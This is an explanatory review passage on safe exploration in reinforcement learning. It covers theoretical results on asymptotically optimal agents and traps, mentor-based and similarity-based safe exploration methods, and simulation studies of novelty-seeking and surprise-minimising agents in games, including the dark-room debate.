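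Suppose an agent keeps passing a ledge, has jumped from it three times without harm, and never jumps again. Imagine a second world identical to the real one up to the fourth jump, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could simulate this world, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there too.

But the agent never makes the fourth jump, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and acts the same way. In the second world, it is one jump away from a value of 1 every time it reaches the ledge. By the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays some distance below 1, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal in that world. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number of jumps.

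Cohen and colleagues call the general result the *Try Everything* lemma. If a situation recurs infinitely often and a program could recognise it, then with probability 1 the agent follows each computable course of action from that situation, for any given number of steps, infinitely often.

The main theorem states that any event, including the agent's destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible. Suppose that a course of action available in some recurring situation would destroy the agent with probability at least ε. The agent keeps trying it, and its chance of surviving N separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^N. If ε is 1 per cent, that chance is at most 37 per cent after 100 tries and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The agent can escape destruction only if such opportunities stop recurring. The same reasoning applies to any other event.

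Cohen and colleagues call an agent *incapacitated* if it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world could lose that ability only by losing a great many others. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which dangerous opportunities may keep recurring but not at a steady rate.

Exploring less and less often does not save the agent. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) notes that an agent exploring with probability 1/t on turn t still explores infinitely often. If one exploratory action in ten is fatal, such an agent has about a 24 per cent chance of surviving a million turns and a 6 per cent chance of surviving a trillion. An agent exploring with probability 1/t² would have an 84 per cent chance of surviving for ever, but even if it survived,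 it would soon stop exploring and so could not meet the goal.

The earlier paper introduced an agent called Inq, which explores more when it expects to gain more information. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, so the theorem applies to it. Information gain did well in the alarm example, but it does not protect the agent when mistakes cannot be undone.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes behavior in the limit and sets no time by which the agent must fail. An agent could work usefully for billions of turns first, so a designer who plans to switch it off after a million may not care.

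"Inaccessible" also covers some harmless cases. A chess program cannot destroy itself, so it satisfies the theorem without having lost anything, and Cohen and colleagues agree that nobody would call it incapacitated. The theorem covers both an agent that has crippled itself and one that somebody has put in a safe place, without separating the two.

Cohen and colleagues report that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything, whether or not the No Heaven assumption holds.

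The theorem depends mainly on the requirement that the agent succeed in "every computable environment". The argument about the ledge requires success even in a world where the fourth jump brings eternal bliss, however improbable that world is. The theorem does not apply to an agent that only has to do well in a narrower set of environments, because that agent can ignore such a world. It also does not apply to an agent that maximises expected reward, which can give that world a tiny probability and decline to jump.

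Cohen and colleagues defend the broad setting by arguing that the real world is not a small, fully visible set of states, and that a difficulty found only in such toy settings might disappear as AI advances. This is a good reason for an agent to consider a very wide range of environments, but a much weaker reason to require success in every one of them, and the proof depends on that requirement.

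### Asking a mentor

An agent can get the missing knowledge by asking somebody. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. Otherwise it lets a mentor act and watches.

The probability of handing over depends on how much Mentee expects to learn. It considers letting the mentor act for m turns, for every length m, and adds up terms of the form

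1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, (η/m) × expected information gain over m turns)

where η sets its general readiness to ask. The sum includes stretches that could have begun a few turns ago, so that Mentee has some chance of completing a long one. The first factor keeps the total from exceeding 1.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and Mentee earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position. Deferral goes to zero because Mentee's initial beliefs leave only a finite amount of information to gain, and deferring at a fixed rate forever would yield an infinite amount. Once the mentor has nothing left to teach it, Mentee can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn, so it would detect if its own policy were earning less.

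The proof requires that Mentee considers both the true environment and the mentor's policy among its possibilities, and that Mentee does not keep becoming more far-sighted. The mentor may be mediocre but has to be trustworthy. Even then, only the exploration is safe, and Mentee may still enter a trap while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

#### The Mentee experiment

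Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 every turn for ever. The agents started with no information about what any square contained. The mentor had the locations of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

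Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor or any of three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of turns, but its deferral rate fell slowly, and it was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

The more impressive result is that Mentee did better than the mentor, its only source of advice. The comparison with the other agents is uneven because none of them had access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps. The averages also depend mostly on the size of the penalty. One early fall in 20 runs lowers the mean by about 1.5 a turn, twice the reward from a dispenser.

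#### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Mentee's guarantees concern the infinite future. Kosoy's *delegative reinforcement learning* bounds regret, which also includes the reward the agent loses while learning. On each turn, the agent either acts or lets an advisor act. The advisor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least some small probability ε of taking the best action.

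The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and for a stretch of turns follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take the same action in the same state. Such an action is safe because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act. It drops hypotheses from the list once they become improbable enough.

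In the corridor, the agent would delegate until the advisor opened a door, which would be the good one. The advisor might wait first, since waiting is not a trap, but ε guarantees that it eventually opens the door. In longer tasks, the agent can learn to do much better than an advisor who mostly picks safe actions at random.

Kosoy's bounds depend on the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of turns the agent takes into account. Regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on regret grows eightfold and the number of delegations doubles. The method requires finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and the worst-case bound on regret grows as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. The designer also has to set the algorithm's parameters for a particular horizon in advance.

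#### Asking in unfamiliar situations

A robot in the real world rarely meets exactly the same state twice, so it cannot ask a mentor about every state. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of turns is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. The agent's chances improve if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

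In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the positive result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states, no resets and irreversible mistakes. Their main assumption is *local generalisation*. If the agent is in state s and copies what the mentor would do in a nearby state s′, the probabilities of what happens next differ from those under the mentor's own choice in s by at most

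L × distance(s, s′)

where L is a constant.

The agent first gets a proposed action from a standard learning algorithm, which is trained on occasional random questions to the mentor. It then looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help because of unfamiliarity and the mentor took that action. If that state is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action.

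Regret, measured against the mentor, and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of turns and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. This growth is sublinear, but close to linear when n is large. Ignoring constants, over a million turns the agent would ask questions on about 3 per cent of them with one dimension and 53 per cent with ten. With ten dimensions, the share would fall to 1 per cent only after 10⁴⁴ turns.

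Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, both because of the number of questions it asks and because it needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are. If a deadly state looks to the agent like a safe one, the agent won't ask for help.

### Inferring safety from nearby states

An agent can also use the similarity between nearby states in place of a mentor. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, study an agent that can measure how safe its current state is. For a rover, the measurement might reflect how level the ground is. A state is safe if its true safety value is above a threshold h, and the values of any two states differ by at most L times the distance between them.

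The agent starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe. A *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole functions, turns its noisy measurements into an estimate with a margin of error for every state. The algorithm, SafeMDP, lets the agent enter a new state s only if it meets three conditions:

- Some state s′ that already qualifies satisfies (lower estimate for s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h.
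- The agent can reach s in one step from the states that already qualify.
- The agent can get back from s to those states without passing through any state that fails the first condition.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the agent's square has an estimate of 5, give or take 1, so the lower estimate is 4. With L = 2, every square up to two steps away satisfies the first condition. With L = 4.5, no other square does, but a few more measurements could shrink the margin of error and raise the lower estimate above 4.5. With L = 7, even the upper estimate of 6 is too low for a neighbouring square to satisfy the condition, and the agent stays where it is.

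Within the safe region, the agent identifies the states where a favourable measurement would expand that region, and goes to the one with the largest margin of error. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and explores everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen precision. Unlike methods that rely on a fallback policy already known to be safe, theirs needs only the starting set. But the agent must know exactly where each action leads, and the designer must know L. The guarantee fails if L is set too low, and the agent may never leave the starting set if L is set too high or the set is too small.

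The agent also never crosses unsafe ground, so it never discovers anything good on the far side. In the corridor with two doors, it would have no way to tell the doors apart and would collect 0.2 a turn forever, which looks the same as freezing but results from the designer's choice.

### Accepting a weaker goal

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent follow an exploration policy if, when recalled at a random moment, it could get home with probability at least δ, rather than with certainty. This probability depends on whether the agent can find a way home, not only on whether one exists. Suppose a clearing has two exits, one leading home and the other to a trap, and the agent considers each equally likely to lead home. A way back certainly exists, but the agent has only an even chance of picking it, so the clearing is off limits for any δ above one half.

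Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. The agent stays within the chosen safety level but may miss some safe exploration. Their method works with any exploration bonus. The remaining risk can add up over repeated trips. If δ = 0.99 and an agent makes a hundred independent trips, each with exactly that chance of return, it has a 37 per cent chance of returning from all of them.

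Other agents have no guarantee of eventual success. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown turn and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of one half to that turn never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. But if it tries the second action on turn 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent takes the certain 1/2 from then on and never finds out whether the second action starts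 to give 1.

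## Simulations of agents rewarded for novelty

The theory shows the direction in which a novelty bonus changes behaviour, but not what a trained neural network will do when the novelty lies near a hazard. Most of the evidence comes from video games, where an agent can die as many times as training requires. Some agents learned to stay alive without a penalty for dying, while others spent their time next to the deadliest hazards.

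### Avoiding death without a penalty

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents without task rewards in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated physics tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. The agents' only reward was a bonus based on the error in predicting features of the next screen. The researchers recorded game scores but did not use them in training.

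They also withheld the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it reveals information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent can score well if it gets +1 for every step it survives. With negative rewards, it would end the game as fast as possible. Either behavior could be mistaken for an effect of the bonus. They therefore let the agent's returns continue past death, so that death was "to be avoided only if it is boring", depending on the discounted bonus the agent could expect from wherever the game put it next.

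Losing the last life usually earned the agent little novelty reward, because it restarted the game from the beginning, which the agent had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, each brick that disappears makes the remaining pattern less familiar, while a new game restores the full wall. The agent therefore learned to keep the ball in play, and its score rose as a by-product.

Novelty-seeking agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games when they used features learned by predicting their own actions, and in 70 per cent when they used features from a frozen random network. Random play is a weak baseline, and in some games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, it could do better than a novelty-seeking agent. Still, in Super Mario Bros., an agent that trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Pong,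 where both paddles were controlled by agents rewarded for prediction error, the rallies grew so long that the game's emulator malfunctioned. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange novelty to guide players through the task, so these results may be due as much to the design of the games as to prediction error.

### What death costs such an agent

The agent's caution in Breakout depends on what happens after it dies. Suppose an agent has reached a part of a game where every step will always give a bonus of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying alive there is worth 100. If the agent dies, it returns to a starting point and gets no bonus for the steps back. It could also try to jump into a secret room worth 300, but a failed jump kills it.

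| What happens at death | Value after death | Effective penalty for dying | Chance of success needed to attempt the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns stop | 0 | 100 | 33% |
| Restart 100 dull steps away | 37 | 63 | 24% |
| Restart 10 dull steps away | 90 | 10 | 5% |
| Death leads to a new level with a bonus of 1.2 a step | 120 | −20 | none |

In the last row, the agent chooses to die. Only the place where it restarts has changed. A designer could produce the same result by accident, for instance by restarting the agent at random locations in a large map it has barely seen.

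The table also shows why an episodic bonus, which stops at game over, should make the agent more careful. Burda and colleagues, using random network distillation, compared this kind of bonus with one that continues past game over on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player searches rooms full of traps for keys and treasure. As the calculation predicts, agents explored more when they lost less by dying. Without task reward, agents whose bonus continued past game over found more rooms, and one run reached 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. With task reward added, these agents still found more rooms, but their average score was about the same.

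A novelty bonus can be high even when the agent dies. In one episode of Montezuma's Revenge, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life, as well as when it narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object.

### Jumping over skulls

The agent that received both the score and the bonus behaved quite differently from the one in Breakout. Burda and colleagues noticed that once it had earned all the task reward it could reliably get, it often interacted repeatedly with hazards. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!

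Their tentative explanation is that dangerous states keep a high bonus because they are difficult to reach, and so may be rarer than safe ones in the agent's past experience. For example, if an agent has spent a million frames on safe ground and 10,000 in mid-air above the skull, a count bonus of 1/√N is 0.001 on the ground and 0.01 in the air. Further jumps reduce this difference only slowly.

The way the agent was trained probably also gave it little reason to avoid the skull. The task part of its value estimate counted rewards only up to game over, but an agent that had already collected everything it knew how to collect had little task reward left to lose. The bonus part continued past game over, so dying mainly meant walking through familiar rooms again.

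This is consistent with the Breakout result. In Breakout, an agent has to survive to reach unfamiliar states, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge some of the least familiar states are right beside the skull. The caution in Breakout was a side effect of the game's layout. The evidence for the skull behaviour comes from watching the agents play, with no count of how often it occurred or how many lives the agents lost to it, so it shows that the behaviour happens but gives little indication of how common or harmful it is.

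### Bonuses near lava

For one task in *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) used a small grid where the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal. They trained agents for 10 million steps with and without various bonuses. They also tried a *surprise memory*, a network that learns to reconstruct the agent's past prediction errors. The bonus is then the reconstruction error, so a familiar kind of prediction error earns little even if it is large. The scores below are average returns multiplied by 100, over five runs.

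| Bonus | Ordinary version | With surprise memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | – |
| Random network distillation | 25 | 71 |
| Prediction error on learned features | 56 | 85 |
| Never Give Up (novelty within and across episodes) | 42 | 70 |
| Error in reconstructing the screen | 29 | 71 |

Every ordinary bonus made the agent worse at the task. Le and colleagues attribute this to vivid states that are hard to predict and that kill the agent. The explanation fits the skull behaviour, but the scores do not prove it, because an agent can also lose reward in this task by taking too long. For three of the four bonuses the standard deviation was between 35 and 40, which suggests that some runs failed almost completely while others did well.

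The lava task also puts a bonus at a disadvantage because agents could solve it without one, so they had little to gain from a bonus and still bore the extra risk. By contrast, in a task where the agent needed a key to open a door, agents scored 0 without a bonus and 48 with random network distillation.

### Agents that do not settle

The phrase "never stop exploring" comes from *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), which computed pseudo-counts with a neural network that models images. Agents with the bonus made progress at very different times in different runs, sometimes late in training, but an agent without it did not show this pattern. Late progress is a benefit of continued exploration, and Ostrovski and colleagues did not mean the phrase as a complaint, so it is weak evidence that such agents fail to settle.

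Other results in the same paper are closer to that failure. The image model learned at a constant rate, so it always gave some extra weight to the latest screens and the bonus never quite reached zero. The agent regularly returned to one side of a room in Montezuma's Revenge that held no reward, for the bonus alone. Ostrovski and colleagues regard the persistent bonus as useful because it marks places the agent can learn to return to. But when they made the bonus 10 or 100 times as large, agents reached record peak scores quickly and could then become unstable and do worse in the long run. The researchers also capped the total reward at 1 per step. A very large bonus hits that cap almost everywhere, so it no longer distinguishes new states from old ones.

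A bonus can also influence an agent after the bonus has gone. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that the value estimates retain it, and that agents may get stuck oscillating between neighbouring states. Suppose each visit moves an estimate one tenth of the way towards the reward just received. If an old bonus has left a square's estimate at 1, and the square now gives no reward, the estimate after n more visits is 0.9ⁿ. It falls below one half after seven visits and below 0.1 after 22. If two adjacent squares both have inflated estimates, the agent visits the one with the higher estimate, which lowers that estimate, then moves to the other, and so on until both estimates have worn down.

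### Televisions in a maze

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues tested the noisy-TV problem in a 3D maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without a bonus, it did not find the goal in any run. With prediction error as a bonus, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

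That is milder than the near-total capture that the theory's exponential formula predicts. The formula describes an agent that maximises only the variety of its observations, whereas the simulated agents also had a goal to find.

Le and colleagues made the distraction harder to escape by letting their agent carry the television and watch fresh white noise at any time while it searched a randomly generated maze for a red box. After 4 million training steps, an agent with no bonus had an average return of about 0.85. Random network distillation with the surprise memory reached about 0.9, roughly 25 per cent above random network distillation alone, and was the only bonus tested that did better than no bonus.

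A frozen target network does not fully avoid the problem of noise. White noise never repeats an image, so the network that learns to copy the frozen one keeps receiving inputs it has not been trained on. In a sample of states from one episode, noise still received the highest bonuses under both versions, though the memory reduced them.

The noisy-TV effect can occur without a television. The large-scale study found no such effect in its games, but Burda and colleagues saw one in Montezuma's Revenge in the random network distillation experiments. They used *sticky actions*, meaning the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next state moved back and forth between two rooms. At the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would carry it across, so its prediction error never went away.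 It scored 400, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation under the same conditions.

### Separating the bonus from the task

One remedy keeps two value estimates, Q for task reward and U for the bonus. The agent picks the action with the highest

Q + κ × U

and the designer can change κ at any moment. Setting it to zero leaves a policy based on task reward alone. With a single estimate of the sum, the designer can stop paying the bonus but cannot remove what the estimate has already absorbed.

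Morere and Ramos tested this on a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and deliver them to a destination. A delivery adds 1 to the score, and each wrong attempt to pick up or drop off subtracts 0.1. They stopped exploration once the agent passed a target score in five test episodes. Agents with separate estimates reached this point after 111 episodes on average and then scored 0.08. Agents with a single estimate took 242 episodes and then scored −33.26, equivalent to the penalty for more than 300 wrong attempts.

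The contrast is so large partly because the bonus never faded. It gave 0 for trying an action in a state for the first time and −1 for every repetition, so it penalized the best route most heavily because the agent had used that route most often. A bonus that shrinks with experience would have a smaller lasting effect. In a related test beside a cliff, the researchers also stopped all learning when they stopped exploration, so the single estimate could not recover.

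Random network distillation also used two estimates because only one of its two reward streams stopped at game over. When both stopped there, using two estimates was no better than using one.

Separate estimates still require somebody to decide when exploration should stop. A *constraint on the final policy* makes this partly automatic. The policy maximises the bonus on condition that it earns at least a minimum amount of task reward:

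expected bonus + λ × (expected task reward − minimum)

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's task performance is below the required minimum, just as the weight on harm rises under a cost constraint when the policy does too much harm. A second policy, trained on task reward alone, could supply the minimum. This works well if the second policy is good, but if it has stopped moving in a corner of the grid, the minimum is 0 and the constraint rules out very little. The method also constrains only the final policy's task performance, so the agent may do a lot of damage during training.

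### Resetting novelty with each game

In *Deep Curiosity Search*, Stanton and Clune (2018) address the opposite problem, a bonus that fades too soon. Suppose an agent explores a hallway with a locked door at the end, uses up the bonus there, and only later finds the key. It then has no incentive to go back. Stanton and Clune divided each room of a game into tiles and gave the agent a bonus the first time it visited each tile in a playthrough. The bonuses reset when the agent lost all its lives and started over.

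After 640 million frames, the agents had a median score of 3,500 on Montezuma's Revenge, matching the best methods of the time, and the best agent explored 15 rooms. On Seaquest, an underwater shooting game with plentiful reward, the median nearly doubled, from 1,791 to 3,443. Results on several other games were poor. The method also had the advantage of reading the agent's position directly from the game's memory, and agents did worse on Montezuma's Revenge without a map of the tiles they had already visited.

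Resetting limits the bonus within each game but makes it permanent throughout training. Stanton and Clune acknowledge that the bonus rewards an agent for exploring every dead end, possibly at the expense of task reward. They suggest reducing the bonus's weight towards the end of training, or using the explorer's experience to train a second agent on task reward alone.

The reset would also cause a problem when returns continue past death. In Breakout, dying was unattractive because it led back to familiar states. If dying makes those states new again, the agent can earn their bonuses again by ending the game. This is the case in the last row of the table on the cost of death.

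### Taking the noise out of the error

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2023) keeps prediction error as the reward but removes the part that no amount of learning could reduce. In the paper's example, a player bets that a hidden die shows six and loses. The player could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that fact, the loss is obvious to anyone who understands the game, so there is nothing left to learn from it.

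The method has two main networks. After each step, one summarises whatever was unpredictable about the outcome, and the other reconstructs the outcome from the old state, the action and this summary. The bonus includes the reconstruction error, which should vanish once the agent has learned how its surroundings work, however random they are. If the summary copied the whole outcome, the error would be zero everywhere and the agent would have no reason to explore. Training therefore also penalises a summary that carries information about the state and action, as a copy of a predictable outcome would.

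Jarrett and colleagues report that this improved exploration in difficult Atari games with sticky actions and preserved performance on Montezuma's Revenge without sticky actions. Unlike features learned by predicting the agent's actions, the method is designed to cope with noise that the agent can trigger itself, such as a television with a remote control. Its success depends on how well the networks separate noise from structure. If the summary absorbs something that the agent could have learned, the agent gets no bonus for learning it.

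Information gain does not need this separation, because the agent gets no reward for noise that teaches it nothing. Suppose an agent watches flips of a fair coin without knowing the coin's bias. Each flip has a surprise of about 0.69, however long the agent watches. After n flips, a flip gives roughly 1/(2n) of information about the bias, which is 0.005 after a hundred flips. Over a million flips, the surprise adds up to about 693,000 and the information to less than 7.

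Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this type converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment's dynamics and rewards. They also report that a planner using such bonuses did substantially better than other methods when task reward was rare or absent. However, large problems require approximations, such as an *ensemble*, a group of models whose disagreement is used to estimate uncertainty. Jarrett and colleagues note that these models often converge on the same outputs too early. The bonus then fades before the agent has learned enough about its environment, and an agent that also avoids harm may freeze.

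None of these remedies makes a dangerous place less attractive while the agent can still learn from it. The surprise memory comes closest, since it raised scores in the lava task, but it does not measure harm.

### Scores that later agents overtook

In 2018, random network distillation scored 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge, beating the previous record of 3,700 and the average human score of 4,753. By 2020, Agent57, which added episodic memory and other techniques, had outperformed the human benchmark on Atari. Jarrett and colleagues credit a later method, BYOL-Explore, with superhuman performance on the hardest games to explore, using a much simpler design. They report that their own version explored Montezuma's Revenge better than any earlier method with sticky actions.

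These advances beat the earlier scores but did not settle the question about danger, because a game score measures how much treasure an agent found and doesn't count how many times it died while learning.

### What free restarts leave out

The Breakout agent had to die and restart many times before it learned that dying led to nothing new. The random network distillation agents typically trained on 128 copies of a game at once, for nearly two billion frames. These experiments show how an agent behaves after it has learned what follows death. A robot on a cliff path has to avoid falling even once, and a novelty bonus gives it no reason to be careful before its first fall.

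Death in these games is also not a trap in the theory's sense, because the agent always comes back. A real trap in which nothing ever happens would provide no further novelty, so an agent that knew this would value it at zero and stay away. But the agent can learn this from its own experience only by entering the trap, and by then it is too late to avoid it.

Games also leave out harm to anything other than the player. The agent in Breakout stayed alive and kept breaking bricks because a broken wall was less predictable than an intact one. The same bonus would reward a household robot for breaking dishes, as long as the robot survived.

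## Simulations of agents rewarded for the familiar

If a designer reverses the sign of the novelty bonus, a household robot has a reason not to break dishes, because a whole dish is easier to predict than a broken one. It may also have a reason to stand in a cupboard all day. Researchers have seen both kinds of behaviour in simulation, and which one appears depends largely on whether the surroundings change when the agent does nothing.

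### A reward for likely states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to minimise surprise (the name stands for surprise minimising reinforcement learning). The agent fits a probability model to the states it has seen so far in the episode. Its reward for the next state is

reward = ln p(next state)

which is the surprise with a minus sign. The model then takes in the new state, and the agent starts a fresh model in the next episode.

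One test environment was a small version of Tetris, with a board four squares wide and ten high. For each square, the model records the share of steps on which a block has occupied it. Suppose that share is one in ten for all forty squares. An empty board then gives a reward of 40 × ln 0.9, or −4.2. A board with blocks on ten squares gives −26.2, so the agent loses reward when blocks pile up where there are usually none.

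The agent can earn more reward by going to states the model already expects, or by changing what the model will expect later. Berseth and colleagues illustrate the second option with a robot that builds a shelter. Building is unfamiliar, but afterwards the robot sees the same walls every day instead of changing weather.

A policy needs access to the model to plan this way. The same Tetris board may give a high reward at step 400 and a low one at step 10, and an agent that saw only the board could not tell why. Berseth and colleagues therefore add the model's parameters and the step number to the state. This expanded state determines the reward completely, so standard learning algorithms apply.

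### What the agents learned

After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent rewarded for familiar states played almost perfectly and did not lose. It matched an agent trained on the task reward, which was −1 for each loss. Two novelty-seeking agents, one of them using random network distillation, built increasingly varied piles instead of clearing rows, and their scores got worse over time.

In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the surprise-minimising agent learned to avoid fireballs. A simulated two-legged robot learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a narrow pedestal while boxes hit it. Novelty-seeking robots jumped off both. The surprise-minimising robot had no explicit penalty for falling, but its reward worked like one because a falling body passes through irregular positions to which its model assigns low probability.

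Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because things go wrong in them unless the agent acts. To measure this, they compared the entropy of the states that trained agents visited with the entropy under random play:

| Environment | Novelty-seeking minus random | Surprise-minimising minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, defending a line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | +1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
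| River Raid | −5.5 | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Gravitar | +30.8 | −26.5 | +4.3 |
| Berzerk | +17.2 | −2.9 | +14.3 |

In Tetris, random play produces about as much variety as novelty-seeking does, and a skilled player can remove much of that variety. In Berzerk, random play produces hardly more variety than an agent that tries to avoid it, so a surprise minimiser has little to learn. Berseth and colleagues expect surprise minimisation to do poorly in most Atari games.

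The measure depends on both the game and how well the agents trained. In River Raid, the surprise minimiser ended up with more entropy than random play, so it failed at its objective.

### Dying to get back to the start

In the appendix to the same paper, however, Berseth and colleagues report that the Doom agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible, because that returned them to a similar starting state. The Tetris agents stacked pieces in a single tower and lost quickly, which also kept entropy low. The researchers had to make the Doom agents invulnerable during training. In Tetris, they cleared the board after a loss and continued the episode, so that the agent could no longer end it by losing.

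In Breakout, a novelty-seeking agent stayed alive because restarting would return it to familiar states. A familiarity-seeking agent may instead die to return to those states. In Tetris, it has a second incentive to end the game early, because its reward is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, and ending the game stops the losses.

This problem affected the robots less. They still learned to fall less often from the cliff and the pedestal when episodes had a fixed length, but they had difficulty learning to stay on a moving treadmill.

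### Adding novelty to familiarity

A surprise minimiser may also fail to find the most predictable place. In one test, enemies chased the agent through a building with a safe room at the far end, behind doors whose positions changed in every episode. The agent did not explore enough to reach the room until the researchers added a count-based novelty bonus. It then learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early in the episode but much less later.

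The two rewards can work together because the novelty bonus compares a state with everything the agent has met during training, while the surprise reward compares it only with the current episode. A route can therefore earn the agent a novelty bonus and still lead to a room where the rest of the episode is uneventful. Adding the novelty bonus also improved the robot's gait on the treadmill but made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal, where the agent already did well.

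Berseth and colleagues also added the reward for familiar states to ordinary task rewards. In walking and in the harder Doom scenario, agents learned faster and had fewer falls or deaths. The walking agent improved further when the researchers started its model with eight recorded walks of 256 steps each, which made walking familiar from the start.

### The dark-room dispute

In an environment without disruption, rewarding an agent for the familiar leads to the dark-room problem, in which the agent avoids surprise by staying where nothing changes. In *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) placed a surprise-minimising agent in a maze where nothing else moved, and it learned to stand still.

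Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued over a similar problem in the *free-energy principle*, Karl Friston's theory that living things survive by minimising free energy, a quantity that is never lower than their surprise. Critics object that the theory implies animals should look for a dark corner, when in fact they play and explore. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

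Thornton, the information theorist, describes a dilemma for the theory that agents act to reduce surprise. Surprise depends on the probabilities an agent assigns to its sensations. If the theory allows any assignment, every behaviour reduces surprise under some assignment, and the theory is true by definition. If the probabilities are the frequencies of raw sensations, the theory implies that an agent will find the least stimulating place available and stay there.

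Friston replies that surprise depends on the organism's model. The entropy of sensations, H(s), is low for any organism in a dark room, but average surprise under a model, H(s|m), is low there only if the organism's model m predicts darkness. Some cave animals have such a model, but most animals expect a changing world.

The reply works only if the agent still expects light after a long stay in the dark. If an artificial agent starts with a tally of 99 light observations and one dark, and adds each new observation to it, the first new dark observation has a surprise of 4.6, against 0.01 for a light one. The agent therefore has a reason to leave. But if something keeps it in the dark for 98 observations, the tally reaches 99 each and light and dark become equally surprising. Any further time in the dark makes darkness the less surprising of the two. A SMiRL agent has this problem because it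 builds its model from the current episode, whereas an animal can avoid it by inheriting a fairly fixed expectation.

Thornton also imagines four robots meant to film a football match. All minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another does nothing because it expects blobs. A third wanders off and finds a tartan flag in a back room, and the last recognises an elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that evolution or a designer would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. The philosopher Clark objects that somebody must first decide what the robot is for and over what period to take the average.

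#### Sun and Firestone's criticism

Sun and Firestone (2020) argue in *The Dark Room Problem* that bodily needs do not solve the problem either. Hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, since it gets steadily worse until the occupant dies. An agent that seeks only accurate predictions could forecast this perfectly and stay in the room.

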